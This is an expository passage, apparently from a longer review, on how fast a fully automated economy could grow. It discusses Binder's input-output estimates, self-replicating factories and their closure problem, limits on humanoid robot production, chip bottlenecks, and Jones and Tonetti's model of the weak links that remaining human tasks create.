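The older figures are rougher because the 1947 tables have only 192 industries and Binder had to assume that each industry owned the same mix of equipment in 1947 as in 1963. The lack of detail probably doesn't explain the decline, because coarser tables tend to give lower rates. For the modern United States, his 45-industry model gives 0.54 a year, while the detailed one gives 0.61. Many products have also changed, so part of the extra machinery may have gone into making better or more varied goods.

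A robot economy could use whichever old methods suited it. Binder used a computer to choose the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for each of 97 goods comparable across years. Choosing a 1972 aluminium smelter meant accepting everything else that went with it, including 1972 construction and law firms, but robots and computers always came from 2017.

Comparisons are most reliable for goods measured in tons or kilowatt-hours. Using only these goods, and leaving out what exists for human workers, he gets growth of 1.12 a year. With all 97 goods, better management and shorter-lived equipment, growth reaches 1.69 to 1.84. His central estimate for the series so far is between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, before allowing for consumption. The upper half of that range relies on comparing inflation-adjusted sales of goods that may have changed considerably.

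### Other estimates

Davidson and Hadshar got a similar answer from two simpler methods. In one, they compared the $2.6 trillion of value that American manufacturing adds to its materials in a year with the $5.4 trillion of capital it uses. This suggests that factories could reproduce their own value in about two years. If they ran day and night and AI managed them well, they might do it in a year or less. But the rest of industry has to double too, including power stations and pipelines, which need far more capital for each dollar they earn.

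Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to estimate how long a robot takes to pay for itself. A robot that works three times as many hours as a person, and twice as productively, does about $240,000 worth of work a year. At a cost of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. That cost assumes existing factories, though, and building new ones quickly is expensive, so they lengthen the estimate to one to two years. Allowing for cheaper AI labour in making the robots brings it back to about a year or less. They put less weight on this method, and give its result as about a year in one place and a few years in another.

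This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the two estimates share much of their data, and Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory method. Hanson's 2001 estimate of 18 months is also close, but it relies on computer prices continuing to halve, which Binder assumes will not happen.

Hanson later suggested that the economy could double in about a month, but that would need methods much better than those in Binder's tables. Even Binder's highest growth rate, 1.84 a year, means a doubling time of four and a half months.

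### How reliable the calculation is

Input-output tables describe each industry's average product. The semiconductor industry makes both simple chips for washing machines and the processors that run AI, but the table lists one average set of inputs for all of them. If an expanding economy mostly needed the products that are harder to make, it would grow more slowly than the table implies. Prices would also affect the estimated growth rate, because they cancel out only when an industry makes a single product.

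The capital data are coarser than the rest. Official figures divide the capital stock among only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gives each of his 398 industries the average for its group. These averages could hide a shortage of one specialised machine. He also treats the economy as closed, so goods America now imports have to come from factories at home.

The calculation may also overstate growth because of how statisticians value old machines. Suppose a machine costs $100 and works equally well for ten years. After five years it may be worth $50, but it still produces as much as when it was new. The official figures that Binder uses subtract depreciation, so on average they might count such machines at about half their original cost. In a fast-growing economy, nearly all machines would be new and cost the full $100, so the economy would need up to twice as much capital for the same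 output. New machines need no replacement for years, but that only partly offsets this. Real machines often lose some efficiency with age, so the error is probably smaller than in this example.

Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Producers usually find cheaper ways of making things as they make more of them, but Binder doesn't account for this. He also ignores any inventions that millions of AI workers might come up with.

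The biggest extrapolation is from an economy that grows by about 2% a year to one that grows by 60% or more. Erdil and Besiroglu give this as a reason to doubt predictions of explosive growth in general, because such predictions apply models far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. A firm can order one more furnace at the list price today, but the 2017 tables contain no evidence about what happens when every firm orders a dozen.

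The calculation also assumes full automation. When Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, he similarly wrote that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Physical limits may also constrain growth later. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that an economy that runs on solar panels cannot grow faster than the panels generate the energy used to make them.

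Binder published the series online without peer review, and he says that AI models wrote much of the appendices. In May 2026 he revised the figures for robots and computing in Part 1 to make them more realistic, which moderately reduced the growth rates.

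## From today's factories to factories that build factories

The growth rates in the previous section are for an economy that already consists mainly of automated mines, steelworks and machine shops. Nobody has yet built even a small factory that can copy itself from raw materials. Engineers have worked on the problem since the 1940s, and the obstacles they found also apply to a whole economy.

### What a factory needs to copy itself

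To copy itself from raw materials, a factory has to mine and refine ore, make parts and assemble them into machines. It also has to generate its own power, repair itself and control all this work. Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on a NASA study of such a factory for the Moon, treat closure as the fundamental problem. For them, closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that the factory can supply, so a factory that needs a human operator to direct it falls short of full closure.

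The factory has to make enough of every part, and make them quickly, not just produce one of each. It also needs tools, and *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that full closure includes every tool used to make the parts. Those tools have parts too, which may require further tools. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of parts, the machines that make them add 500 new kinds, the machines that make those add 250, and so on. The list ends at 2,000. But if each part adds one or more new kinds on average, the list never ends and the factory cannot reach closure.

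The last few per cent of a factory's mass that it cannot make itself matter because total imports grow with the number of factories being built. Suppose a 100-ton factory copies itself once a year but has to import 5% of the mass of each copy, or 5 tons.

| Year | Factory at start of year (tons) | Imports during the year (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 80 |
| 10 | 51,200 | 2,560 |
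| 15 | 1.6 million | 82,000 |
| 20 | 52 million | 2.6 million |

If the supplier can send at most 80 tons a year, then from the sixth year the factory can add only 1,600 tons a year, and it stops doubling annually. Raising closure from 95% to 99% would let the same imports support 8,000 tons of new factory a year. That is five times as much, but it allows only 2.3 more doublings. In the long run, a factory that needs any import can grow no faster than the supply of that import.

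Freitas and Zachary cite studies concluding that space factories not designed to copy themselves could reach 90% to 96% closure. The rest would be "vitamin parts", light items that are hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Mass is a poor measure of how hard parts are to make, since a few kilograms of chips could take more equipment to make than tons of girders.

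The world's industry makes all its own machines, though with human labour. Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be. Davidson and Hadshar think individual robots probably won't be able to copy themselves, and expect self-replication to take a whole set of factories working together.

### Self-copying machines in theory and practice

Von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate an economy's fastest growth rate, also founded the theory of self-copying machines. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes his best-known design, a robot surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. The robot follows instructions on a memory tape for which parts to find and how to join them. After building a second robot, it copies the tape into the new one and switches it on.

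The robot uses the tape in two ways. It follows the instructions to build a new body, then copies the tape without interpreting it. Because the robot copies the tape directly, the tape doesn't have to describe itself. This answers the sceptics' objection that such a machine would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann described this robot only informally. His mathematical demonstration used a different model, a grid of squares that each take one of 29 states and change according to their neighbours' states. His work showed that self-copying involves no logical contradiction, but in the robot design the parts came ready-made and free. The NASA team showed how much the supplied parts matter with the extreme example of a robot that can "reproduce" very easily because it only has to insert a fuse into an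 otherwise finished robot.

The team met in the summer of 1980 to design a factory that would use lunar soil as its raw material. Freitas and Zachary describe a 100-ton "seed" that would land on the Moon and spend a year setting itself up. Mining robots would collect soil, a chemical plant would extract the useful elements, and other machines would make parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The seed would need about 1.7 megawatts of power and would produce another 100 tons of its own components each year. These figures were design targets. The team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly launch that much. Freitas and Zachary call their numbers for the components "only crude estimates".

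They calculated that such a factory could produce about a million tons a year after ten years and four billion after 18. The four billion figure assumes that all the machines cooperate and that each new one starts work as soon as it is ready. If each seed instead built its own copy alone, and the copy started work only when complete, output after 18 years would be about 13 million tons a year, lower by a factor of about 300. Construction delays have the same effect in Binder's calculation.

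NASA never built the factory. The team had proposed to work towards it in stages, with a robot building a copy of itself first from finished parts, then from metal bars and sheets, and finally from ore. These stages are still useful for judging real machines.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reviewed the theory and experiments on physical self-copying systems. An example they give shows why the idea appealed to space planners. A 100-ton plant on the Moon that could not copy itself would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells. If the number of plants could double every year, there would be about 1,000 after ten years, and these could finish the job in another six.

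More recent designs let the factory start with low closure. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, modelled a lunar industry that begins with 12 metric tons of equipment, landed over about 20 years. People would operate the machines remotely at first, and the industry would gradually make more of its own equipment until it needed no imports. By then it would have 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. If rockets delivered 41 tons instead, to support faster manufacturing, it could reach 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots. These results come from what Metzger and colleagues call simple modelling, and nobody has tested whether the industry could make the last items it would otherwise import.

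The RepRap project, which began at the University of Bath in 2005, designed a 3D printer that can print many of its own plastic parts. In 2008 one of its printers made the plastic parts for a copy, which then printed parts itself. People still bought the motors, electronics, metal rods and plastic, and assembled the printer.

Factories that make robots have automated assembly more than the production of parts. Freitas and Zachary reported that FANUC, a Japanese company, planned to open a plant where robots would make other robots, supervised by 100 people. It expected to need 200 people within five years, less than a tenth of the workforce of an ordinary machine factory with the same output. Robots now commonly help build robots, but suppliers with human workers still provide the motors, gears and chips, so even the most automated plants are not far beyond NASA's first stage.

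### Robots in 2026

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled over six years, according to Davidson and Hadshar. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 robot arms in 2025. If production kept growing at its 2022 to 2025 pace, the number of arms made each year would take about eight years to double.

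Production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, but reached only about 16,000 in 2025. Denain and Rivière consider this trend unreliable because it started from almost nothing. Most humanoids cannot yet do much useful work, and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Four-legged robots are a better guide, because firms buy them for inspection and security. Manufacturers made about 81,000 of them in 2025, and production has been doubling every ten months.

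Companies have delivered far fewer humanoid robots than they targeted. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reported that Tesla planned to make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reported that Tesla had not disclosed any verified Optimus from its production line by its July 2026 earnings call. Tesla was still installing its first production lines, and Elon Musk told analysts that the robot had no existing supply chain. Agility Robotics says its Oregon factory can build more than 10,000 robots a year, but Denain and Rivière put its current output at 150 to 500.

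Prices vary just as widely. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and that Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for its full-size robot. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the parts alone for a typical humanoid at roughly $30,000 to $150,000. High prices keep sales low, which gives suppliers little reason to invest in the mass production that would lower prices. Binder's assumption of $30,000 for a finished robot therefore depends on a scale of production that does not exist yet.

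Public evidence on robots' reliability comes mostly from their makers. Figure, an American company, reported in 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours. This was real factory work, but it was one repetitive task, and we cannot tell from the totals how often people had to step in. If a robot needs help for five minutes in every hour, one person can look after at most twelve. A robot workforce that doubled every year would then soon run out of people to look after it.

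### How quickly humanoid production could rise

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money were no obstacle. They assume human engineers and workers still run the factories. New robot plants could open in China within six to nine months, while a new plant in the West usually takes two years or more. Converting an American car plant can take six to ten months.

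To make ten million humanoids a year, about 600 times the 2025 figure, manufacturers would need roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take around 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. These are manageable numbers for the world's car-making countries.

Parts are a tighter limit, and the worst shortage would be in precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A typical humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. In the fairly simple design that Denain and Rivière costed, six are planetary reducers. The world makes about three million of those a year, so even if robot makers bought every one, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three or more times as many reducers.

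The car industry's capacity to build robots looks far larger when measured by weight. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* notes that the world makes about 90 million cars a year and assumes that car factories could switch to making robots with 50% efficiency. At 1,500 kg for a car and 80 kg for a robot, that would be more than 800 million robots a year. The gap between 800 million and 500,000 shows why closure by mass can mislead, since steel and assembly halls are plentiful but a robot also needs gears to move.

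Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and factories could make more of them. If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The estimates leave out robots building robots, which could speed up production after the first few waves.

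### Starting from the present economy

An automated economy would need to multiply other things besides robots. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how long today's American economy would take to reach its fastest growth path if AI and robots could replace all workers from the first day.

He starts with a simple model in which investors build a separate, fully automated sector. The sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate g. It also receives a share f of the rest of the economy's output each year. If the economy needs k dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, the new sector matches the old economy's output after:

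time = ln(1 + g × k / f) / g

With g at 0.6 a year and k at 3, this takes about 4.5 years if f is 13%, roughly the share of GDP that Americans now invest in physical capital. If f is only 0.1%, it takes about 12.5 years. Binder's own results are about five and twelve years. Investing 130 times less delays this by only about eight years, because once the automated sector exists, most of its growth comes from its own output.

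Binder's fuller model covers 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides what each one should produce and where to build new capacity, without letting consumption fall below today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months, because they start small compared with what fast growth requires. Among the industries that matter for growth, energy grows most slowly, because it is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less room to redirect resources towards it, and because power stations need a lot of capital. Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's size, since every industry uses it.

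The first doubling takes longer because the machine industry starts out small. Suppose an economy has power stations worth $100 and a machine industry that makes $10 of equipment a year. Using all of that equipment to build power stations would double electricity output in ten years. If the machine industry instead spends three years doubling its own capacity every year, it can make $80 of equipment a year. It can then build $100 of power stations in another 1.25 years, so the first doubling takes 4.25 years. The next doubling needs $200 of power stations. The machine industry takes one year to double again, to $160 a year, and 1.25 years to build them, so the second doubling takes 2.25 years.

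Binder's full model gives a similar pattern. The figures in the table are for factories that run around the clock. The construction delay is the average time between using resources to build something and putting it to work.

| Maximum share of output invested | Construction delay | First doubling of energy output | Further time to second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
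| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | More than 3.3 years |

He thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. The second takes about half as long if people invest 50% of output and the delay is half a year, but the speedup is smaller if they invest 30%. Investing more than about 70% hardly helps, because the industries that make equipment cannot expand any faster.

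Taking existing buildings and machines apart would not help much either. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but much of this is housing, which people are living in and which would do little to help make steel. Even if builders could recover all the materials in unneeded buildings and equipment, they would save at most a few months.

The model's robot population passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder finds the early years broadly similar to Denain and Rivière's estimates, but his model has automated labour from the start, while theirs relies on human workers. Agreement on the number of robots also does not test his figures for power stations or steel.

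Real investors would not coordinate as well as Binder's planner. Some would wait to see whether the robots worked, and builders would take time to learn automated methods. Binder acknowledges that these delays could lengthen the transition. But firms might shift towards robots and heavy industry before full automation arrives, which would shorten it. In his article for general readers, he expects the rush for machinery and construction workers to raise the price of physical goods at first, and perhaps to draw more people into factories. Households could therefore face higher prices for several years before robots made goods cheaper.

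### The dispute over chips

Some readers of Binder's series think advanced chips could delay the whole expansion. Chip factories are extremely complex and take years to build, so even a huge rise in spending might not double their output every year. A shortage might appear only after several doublings, when the economy had used up the slack in existing production.

Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips would be only a small part of the capital stock, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost. If chip factories take longer to build, he thinks the economy can compensate by expanding the sector more. He doubted that chips would be a bottleneck but said he had not investigated this in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden within a larger industry in his data.

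Chip factories can limit growth even if they are a small share of the capital stock, just as vitamin parts can be small but essential. Suppose chip output has to grow at 0.6 a year and a new chip factory takes three years to build. At any time, the factories under construction would need about five times the capacity of all the existing ones. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, so it and its suppliers would have to grow just as quickly.

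How much this matters depends on how much computing each robot needs. Using Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, Binder calculates that a server with eight AI chips could control about 30 robots working around the clock. Twenty million robots would then need about 5 million chips. If each robot needed 100 times as much computing, which is within the range of uncertainty about the brain, the total would rise to about 500 million chips. The servers and data centres would then cost about $28 trillion, close to a year of American GDP. Binder accepts that a factor of 1,000 could slow growth considerably, but he expects falling computing costs to solve the problem fairly soon.

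Many robots could probably use older types of chip, which more companies can make, and specialised tasks may need far less computing than a human brain performs. These are good reasons to doubt that chips would stop the first doubling of heavy industry. A later shortage is harder to dismiss, because Binder's 71 industries group chips with other electronics, so a shortage of chips alone would not show up.

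### American industry in the Second World War

American mobilisation between 1940 and 1944 is the best historical test of how quickly a large economy can change what it makes. Car companies switched to making planes and tanks, and yearly output of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 to about 96,000. Denain and Rivière calculate that fighter plane production went from growing 25% a year to growing 2.8-fold a year. Tank production was already growing 2.6-fold a year and sped up to 4.5-fold.

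Starting a new industry took longer. Even with enormous government investment, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. This is a useful comparison for humanoid robots, which also lack an established supply chain.

The whole economy grew much less than aircraft production. Between 1940 and 1944, real GDP rose by about three quarters and electricity generation by a little over half, a pace at which generation would have doubled in just over six years. This fits Binder's finding that machinery can expand much faster than energy, although his central estimate of four to five years for the first doubling is faster than the wartime pace.

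The war economy had some advantages that an automated one would lack. Millions of Americans were still out of work in 1940, many factories had spare capacity, and the government could order companies to stop making cars. But by 1943 the war economy had run short of workers, a shortage that robots could prevent. An automated economy would also put much more of its output into machines that make machines, whereas bombers and tanks added nothing to America's capacity to produce. The war shows that a government can redirect industry within two or three years, but we can't infer from it how fast industry would grow if most of its output went back into factories.

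## Tasks that stay with people, and how much they hold growth back

If some essential tasks still needed people, a highly automated economy could run short of workers, as the American war economy had by 1943. Economists call such tasks weak links because production requires them and more of something else is a poor substitute. Michael Kremer named his 1993 version of the idea the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and could not have been offset by better engines.

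### What unlimited software would be worth

If everyone could have as much software as they wanted for nothing, the United States would be only about 2% richer, according to a calculation that Jones uses in his talks. Software makes up about 2% of GDP. The calculation comes from a formula in Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, for what happens when machines do some tasks without limit and everything else stays as it was:

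new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of spending on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one makes up for less of another. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so a small group of tasks adds about its own share of spending.

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
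|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

The last column is based on the assumption that cognitive work earns a third of GDP, which is half of labour's two-thirds share. Jones's essay also gives 19%, but for a larger share, half of all inputs. Together, those two figures imply an elasticity of 0.2.

The results depend heavily on the elasticity between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3 for two reasons. First, most studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital find elasticities below one, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because those studies also capture firms switching tasks from people to machines. Second, computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.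 If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it got cheaper. Jones gives the example of inverting a matrix, which a computer can do very quickly, but only after a person has decided which matrix to invert.

The formula leaves out what happens to the people and equipment that now produce software. If they all moved to other work, output would rise by about another 2%. More importantly, the 2% covers only what software already does. If free software also took over accountants' work, the calculation would have to include their earnings.

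### Baumol's cost disease

William Baumol described a similar problem in the 1960s. Four musicians take as long to play a string quartet as they did in Beethoven's time, so musicians have not become more productive in the way factory workers have. But their pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

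Suppose 50 workers make goods and 50 look after children, each producing one unit, and people always want equal amounts of goods and childcare. If each factory worker becomes ten times as productive, about 9 workers can make the goods and 91 can look after children. Output of both rises from 50 to about 91, an increase of 82%. If factories needed no workers at all, output of both could reach only 100, double the original level. As factories improve, childcare grows from half of all spending to nearly all of it.

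The same reasoning explains why automating part of a job can raise the pay of those who do it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more, since their work involves much more than reading scans. Growiec draws the same distinction for the whole economy in *Automation, Partial and Full*, where automating some steps of a task raises demand for people to do the rest, but automating every step lowers demand for human labour.

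### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti treat production as a fixed set of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. Firms give a task to machines once machines can do it more cheaply. Machines and people can both get better at their tasks, at different rates.

To use this model, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each one machines did in different decades. By these estimates, machines did about 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

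The model divides TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = general improvement + capital's share of income × machines' lead

Machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people improve at theirs. General improvement is everything else, including people's own progress. From 1950 to 2023, total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate general improvement at no more than −0.1% a year, which puts machines' lead at 3.6 percentage points or more and means that almost all the growth came from machines getting better. They suspect that a graduate today would not be much better at inverting matrices without a computer than a graduate in 1950.

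In this model, a firm automates a task when machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine gets cheaper relative to a worker. If its relative cost falls by 3.6% a year, the task is about 30% cheaper after ten years than if the firm had kept the worker.

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. The machines' tasks would have become so cheap that hardly any spending went to them, so improving them further would have made little difference. For other industries, they stop new automation in 1987 instead, which removes 20% of TFP growth in computers and 50% or more in cars, shops and software.

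These results rely heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines took over tasks at only half the estimated pace, their minimum lead in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The 87% figure ranges from 57% to more than 100% of TFP growth when Jones and Tonetti try elasticities from 0.1 to 0.5. In their January draft, they called the use of ChatGPT the weak link in their results.

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much a unit of capital could produce if the human tasks around it never ran short of labour. This amount fell by 1.0% a year between 1950 and 2023, or by about half, because firms spread their machines over more tasks. The estimate agrees with Binder's finding that American industry has become less suited to rapid self-copying. Binder used very different data and found a fall of similar size.

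### Jones and Tonetti's simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then run the model forward, with machines taking over tasks in both research and production. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the resulting output pays for more research.

The simulations use two rates of improvement. In one, machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Each rate is simulated with three possibilities for the long run. The table gives the results from the March 2026 draft.

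| Human tasks in the long run | Machines improve as in the past | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| None | Growth eventually explodes, but is 2.5% in 2075 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| A share that shrinks towards zero | 2.5% growth in 2075, rising very slowly towards 19% | Growth of 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040; income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| A small share for ever | Growth rises for decades, then falls towards 0.5% | Growth rises, then falls towards 0.5% |

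Infinite income in the model means that growth keeps accelerating without limit, but in reality some constraint would have to intervene first. The bottom row shows the cost disease in its pure form. People keep some tasks and machines supply everything else in abundance, so growth depends entirely on how quickly people get better at their tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

If improvement continues as it has in the past, the three futures are almost identical for the next 75 years. Economists therefore could not tell from a country's GDP whether it was heading for explosive growth or no growth.

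The figures have changed between drafts, and Jones and Tonetti warn that they may change again. The January draft attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to the spread of automation and put machines' lead at a minimum of 5 points across all industries. The March draft lowered that minimum to about 3. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's contribution at around half. The January draft projected that income per person in 2060 would be 19% higher than with constant growth, and the March draft reduced this to 13%. That still looks too high for the March growth rates. If growth rises from 2.0% to only 2.5% by 2075, income would be about 13% above its old trend in 2075, but less than 8% above it in 2060. Slides from May raise growth in 2040 in the faster scenario from 9.6% to 13.0%.

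The assumption that people always invest 20% of output also keeps growth low. In the robot economy described earlier, raising investment from 20% to 80% increased growth thirteenfold. People would have good reason to invest more if machines could do nearly everything.

### Signs of a coming acceleration

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus proposed several tests of whether the economy is nearing a singularity, in which growth accelerates without limit. In his model this can happen if computing readily replaces other inputs. Capital's share of income should then rise and productivity growth should speed up. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

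More recent data are mixed. Jones and Tonetti's figures show capital's share of American business income rising from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, as Nordhaus's model would predict before a take-off. But the share of income going to computers has fallen, which suggests the opposite, and Trammell and Korinek found little sign of a change in overall growth up to 2025. If Jones and Tonetti's simulations are right, economists should not expect a clear signal in GDP this early.

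Other forecasts cover only the next decade. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports that he lowered this to less than 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are hard for AI to learn, such as those with no clear measure of success. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes his method as combining estimates of which tasks AI affects with estimates of how much it saves on each. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, the gain would be about 0.75%.

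Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices of data and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over a decade, instead of his less than 0.1 points a year. Binder objects that such forecasts in effect assume that AI keeps its 2023 abilities, which is a fair objection to a forecast that runs to the mid-2030s. The method would still work with a longer list of tasks and larger savings, as long as machines do only a modest part of the work.

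### How fast will machines take over the remaining tasks?

The sharpest replies to Jones and Tonetti concern the pace of automation. A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The blogger expects that by about 2030 robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person, and thinks this explains nearly all of his disagreement with Jones. Once machines can do all the work that growth requires, he argues, the remaining weak links will be things like energy, and the elasticity between human tasks and machine tasks will stop mattering.

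In the model, when capital's share of income is stable, output per person grows at roughly the rate at which people themselves improve, plus 1.43 times the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. For output per person to grow 30% a year, machines would have to take over about 21% of those tasks annually, twelve times the pace since 1950. This would halve the work left to people every three or four years.

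Bayesian Investor's main evidence that this could happen is how quickly AI has improved at cognitive tasks, including on tests of how long a task AI systems can complete. Those tests mostly measure work on computers, and he extends the trend to physical work. This is the weakest step in his argument, because most humanoid robots still do little useful work. He is right, though, that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

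Adoption takes time even when the technology works. *AI and Scale* (2026), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, projects that by 2035 only 23% of American firms will use computer vision to automate tasks, though those firms will have 60% of all employees. Big firms adopt it first because training a system has a large fixed cost.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions the model's structure as well as the data. In the model, a new idea helps with every task, but Coey argues that real inventors would concentrate on bottlenecks, where a solution is worth most. This is reasonable, but inventors had the same incentive in the decades that Jones and Tonetti measured, so the estimates already include its effect. Faster automation would therefore require AI to make this targeted research more effective.

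Coey also points out that the model has no separate stock of AI workers that firms could expand, and no way for AI to improve itself faster than other technologies. In the model, firms also have to choose between people and machines for each task, while many people now work together with AI. If AI made nurses or electricians more productive, tasks that stayed with people could improve by more than 0.5% a year. Coey grants that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

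Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differ mostly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

### If people keep one task in twenty

Binder argues that a few tasks only people can do would hold back growth less than economists think. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. He expects machines could probably do the last tasks by then.

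This arithmetic is correct if tasks have to stay in fixed proportions and all the workers freed by automation move to the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's model gives larger gains because its elasticity of 0.3 allows some substitution between tasks. Suppose people at first divide their time equally among all tasks, and machines then do 95% of them without limit. Output rises about 72-fold if all the freed workers move, but only 3.6-fold if none do. The formula behind the 2% for software assumes that nobody moves, which is one reason its gains are so small. Binder and Jones therefore disagree more about what happens to the freed workers than about weak links.

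Not everyone would move, and those who did would take time to become good at the work. The table shows how this lowers Binder's limit when tasks stay in fixed proportions.

| Freed workers who move | Their productivity compared with experienced workers | Output can grow to | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Equal | 20 times | 4.3 |
| All | Half | 10.5 times | 3.4 |
| Half | Half | 5.8 times | 2.5 |
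| A quarter | Half | 3.4 times | 1.8 |
| None | – | No growth | 0 |

If the number of useful workers is halved, the economy can double about one time fewer before it runs short of people. Even with substantial losses, it could still double two or three times.

Retraining takes time as well. At one doubling a year, output would grow twentyfold in a little over four years. American electricians usually spend four or five years as apprentices, so if the remaining work were as skilled as theirs, the economy would need most of its new workers before they had qualified. There would also be up to nineteen trainees for each experienced worker, and teaching them would leave experienced workers less time for their own work. In the Second World War, aircraft factories and shipyards trained many newcomers within months, partly by splitting skilled jobs into simple steps. But the tasks that machines still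 can't do may be the ones that nobody has managed to split up this way.

The cost of retraining is probably less of a problem than the time. Binder gives no estimate, but at $100,000 each, retraining 150 million American workers would cost $15 trillion, or about half a year of GDP. That would be worth paying for an economy several times the size, and workers who learned the skills still needed would earn more because those skills would be scarce. Getting people to move may be harder. A former accountant in Boston might not want to work at a copper mine in Arizona at any likely wage.

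The supply of workers could also be larger than Binder's arithmetic implies. Only about one in seven American workers is in manufacturing, construction or mining. If the tasks that limited growth were in those industries, people from the rest of the economy could move into that work.

Binder's reply is convincing for the first two or three doublings, but less so for the full twentyfold rise, which would require nearly everyone to become skilled at the remaining work within a few years. Machines may also not learn the last tasks as soon as he expects. Those tasks are last because they are hard to automate, and the faster the economy grows, the less time engineers have to work on them.

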